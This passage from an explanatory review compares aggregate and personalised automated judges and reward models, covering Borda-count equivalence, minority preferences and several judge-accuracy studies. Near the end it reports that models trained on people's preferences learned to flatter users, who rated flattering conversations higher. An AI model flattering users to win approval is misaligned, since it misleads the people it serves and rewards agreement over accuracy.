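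$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

The proof is short. When the fit is as good as possible, each text's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

The right side is the Borda count times $n-1$. The left side is larger for texts with higher rewards, so the two orders must be the same. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists.)

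Adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y, so X has the higher reward. Now add a copy of Y with a misplaced comma, which everyone ranks just below Y. X still beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Y beats X 40% of the time and beats its copy every time, so its Borda count is 0.7 and it now ranks first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that generators produce many such paraphrases, and that how many each answer gets is largely an accident of sampling. Real reward models follow the theorem only roughly, because they are trained on few comparisons per prompt and tend to give similar texts similar scores.

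Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger for minorities with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. If 80% of users choose answers without this information, those answers get a reward 1.39 higher than answers with it, no matter how much the other 20% need it.

### Business ideas: the same expert's scores or other experts' scores

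Since averages can hide differences between raters, an automatic judge might do better by imitating one person. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the merit of ideas, not on wording. Language models had developed 307 product ideas from patents. Experts in language processing (12), computer science (11) and materials chemistry (4) scored these ideas on six criteria, giving 3,109 scores in total. The experts often agreed no better than chance. For example, alpha among the language-processing experts ranged from −0.23 for whether customers need the product to 0.48 for market size.

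Hirota and colleagues then had language models predict each expert's scores under three conditions. The zero-shot judge was given only the scoring guide. The aggregate judge was also given up to nine ideas scored by other experts, and the personalised judge was given up to nine scored by the expert it had to imitate. The examples never came from the same patent as the idea being scored.

With four Qwen3 models, the personalised judge usually agreed most with the expert, and the zero-shot judge often had an alpha near zero. The table gives the alphas for GPT-5 mini and, for the tests with nine examples, the share of ideas in each expert's top half that were also in the judge's top half.

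| Criterion | Alpha, aggregate | Alpha, personalised | Top half shared, aggregate | Top half shared, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 | 66% | 64% |
| Need | 0.19 | 0.40 | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 | 49% | 67% |

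Much of the gain in alpha could come from matching each expert's strictness, since the experts' average scores differed considerably. One expert gave a tool for medical records a 2 for innovativeness, as did the personalised judge, while the aggregate judge gave it a 4, although the two judges described the idea in much the same way.

The overlap between top halves is better evidence of a difference in standards, because strictness doesn't affect it. Two random halves would overlap by 50%. Averaged over the six criteria, the overlap rises only from 58% to 62%, and for innovativeness it falls by 12 percentage points.

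### Judges that see a person's past choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on choices between chatbot answers from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. The table shows the accuracy of judges based on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Judge | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
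|---|---|---|
| Prompted, knows nothing about the user | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Prompted, with the user's demographics | 53.9% | – |
| Prompted, with the user's past choices | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Reward model trained on pooled choices | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| The same, with a description inferred from the user's past choices | 64.0% | 72.2% |

Past choices improved the prompted judge's score by 3 to 5 points, and on Chatbot Arena each additional choice added about 0.8 points. But a reward model trained on everyone's choices did much better, and adding personal information made no clear difference. The prompted judges were at a disadvantage, because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five such judges had disagreed. Even so, these results give little reason to personalise a judge when plenty of pooled data are available.

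A model may predict a person's judgements better when it sees their reasons as well as their choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* used 4,200 judgements by 32 trained annotators, who could also answer "neutral". In its best setting, the model saw eight of a person's judgements and their spoken reasons for them. *PERSONAJUDGE* reports that accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness. The gain is probably somewhat exaggerated because this was the best of 64 settings. Collecting the reasons also took about five times as long per item as recording clicks.

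The personalised judge should be most useful when someone disagrees with the majority. On such items, the method predicted the person's answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, averaged over all settings. The researchers note that a judge predicting the majority would score zero here. However, picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%. The method also worked less well for people who often departed from the consensus, the same people for whom a judge that predicts the average rater works worst.

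### Judges that get only a description

Demographic descriptions work worse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 language models predict how 971 people rated the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of texts. They measured how closely the predicted spread of ratings in each group matched the actual spread. Describing the group improved predictions for five of the 12 models trained to follow instructions, worsened them for five and made no difference for two.

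The average effect was close to zero, but the models matched some groups' ratings less well. For offensiveness, telling a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators' ratings by 0.074. The models seem to have exaggerated some real differences and invented others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average, but the description raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Models given no description matched White and college-educated annotators best, so leaving it out does not make a judge neutral.

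More detail about a rater does not necessarily make an automatic judge more accurate. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that adding demographic attributes can reduce agreement with people. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fuller profile of each returning PRISM participant, including the person's own account of their values and of how an AI should behave. After reading the participant's conversations with four chatbots, the model picked out their favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings identified the favourite from their rankings 68.8% of the time. Yet a judge that predicts individuals poorly can still predict a population very well. The simulated rankings reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), apart from swapping the top two.

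### Suiting the user and pleasing the user

A personalised judge is right for a system that adapts to its users, because it measures whether a particular user would like a text. An average judge would have marked down some of the restaurant recommendations that suited A because B disliked them. But a personalised judge needs ratings from each user, and a judge trained to predict what people like will also learn to reward flattery. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, models trained on people's preferences became half a point more flattering and agreeable on a ten-point scale. Participants rated flattering conversations higher, even after adjusting for length. Developers should therefore check facts separately, using the same standard for every user.

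A high score from a personalised judge may also just mean that the text is good, or that it looks personalised. *APM* (2026) avoids this by giving simulated users random preferences, so that each user is equally likely to want a given style principle or its opposite. A generator that does not adapt to the user then averages 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, regardless of the quality of its writing, and only adapting can raise its expected score.

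An average judge needs no data from the user and gives everyone the same score for a text, so its results are easy to compare. It suits texts that many people will read, such as weather forecasts, as long as developers check which readers it serves badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each text instead of a single one, which can make a minority's views more visible. A text that half the readers love and half dislike should get a wider range than one that everybody finds mediocre. But if the training data are anonymous choices, a wide range could equally mean that people were choosing almost at random.
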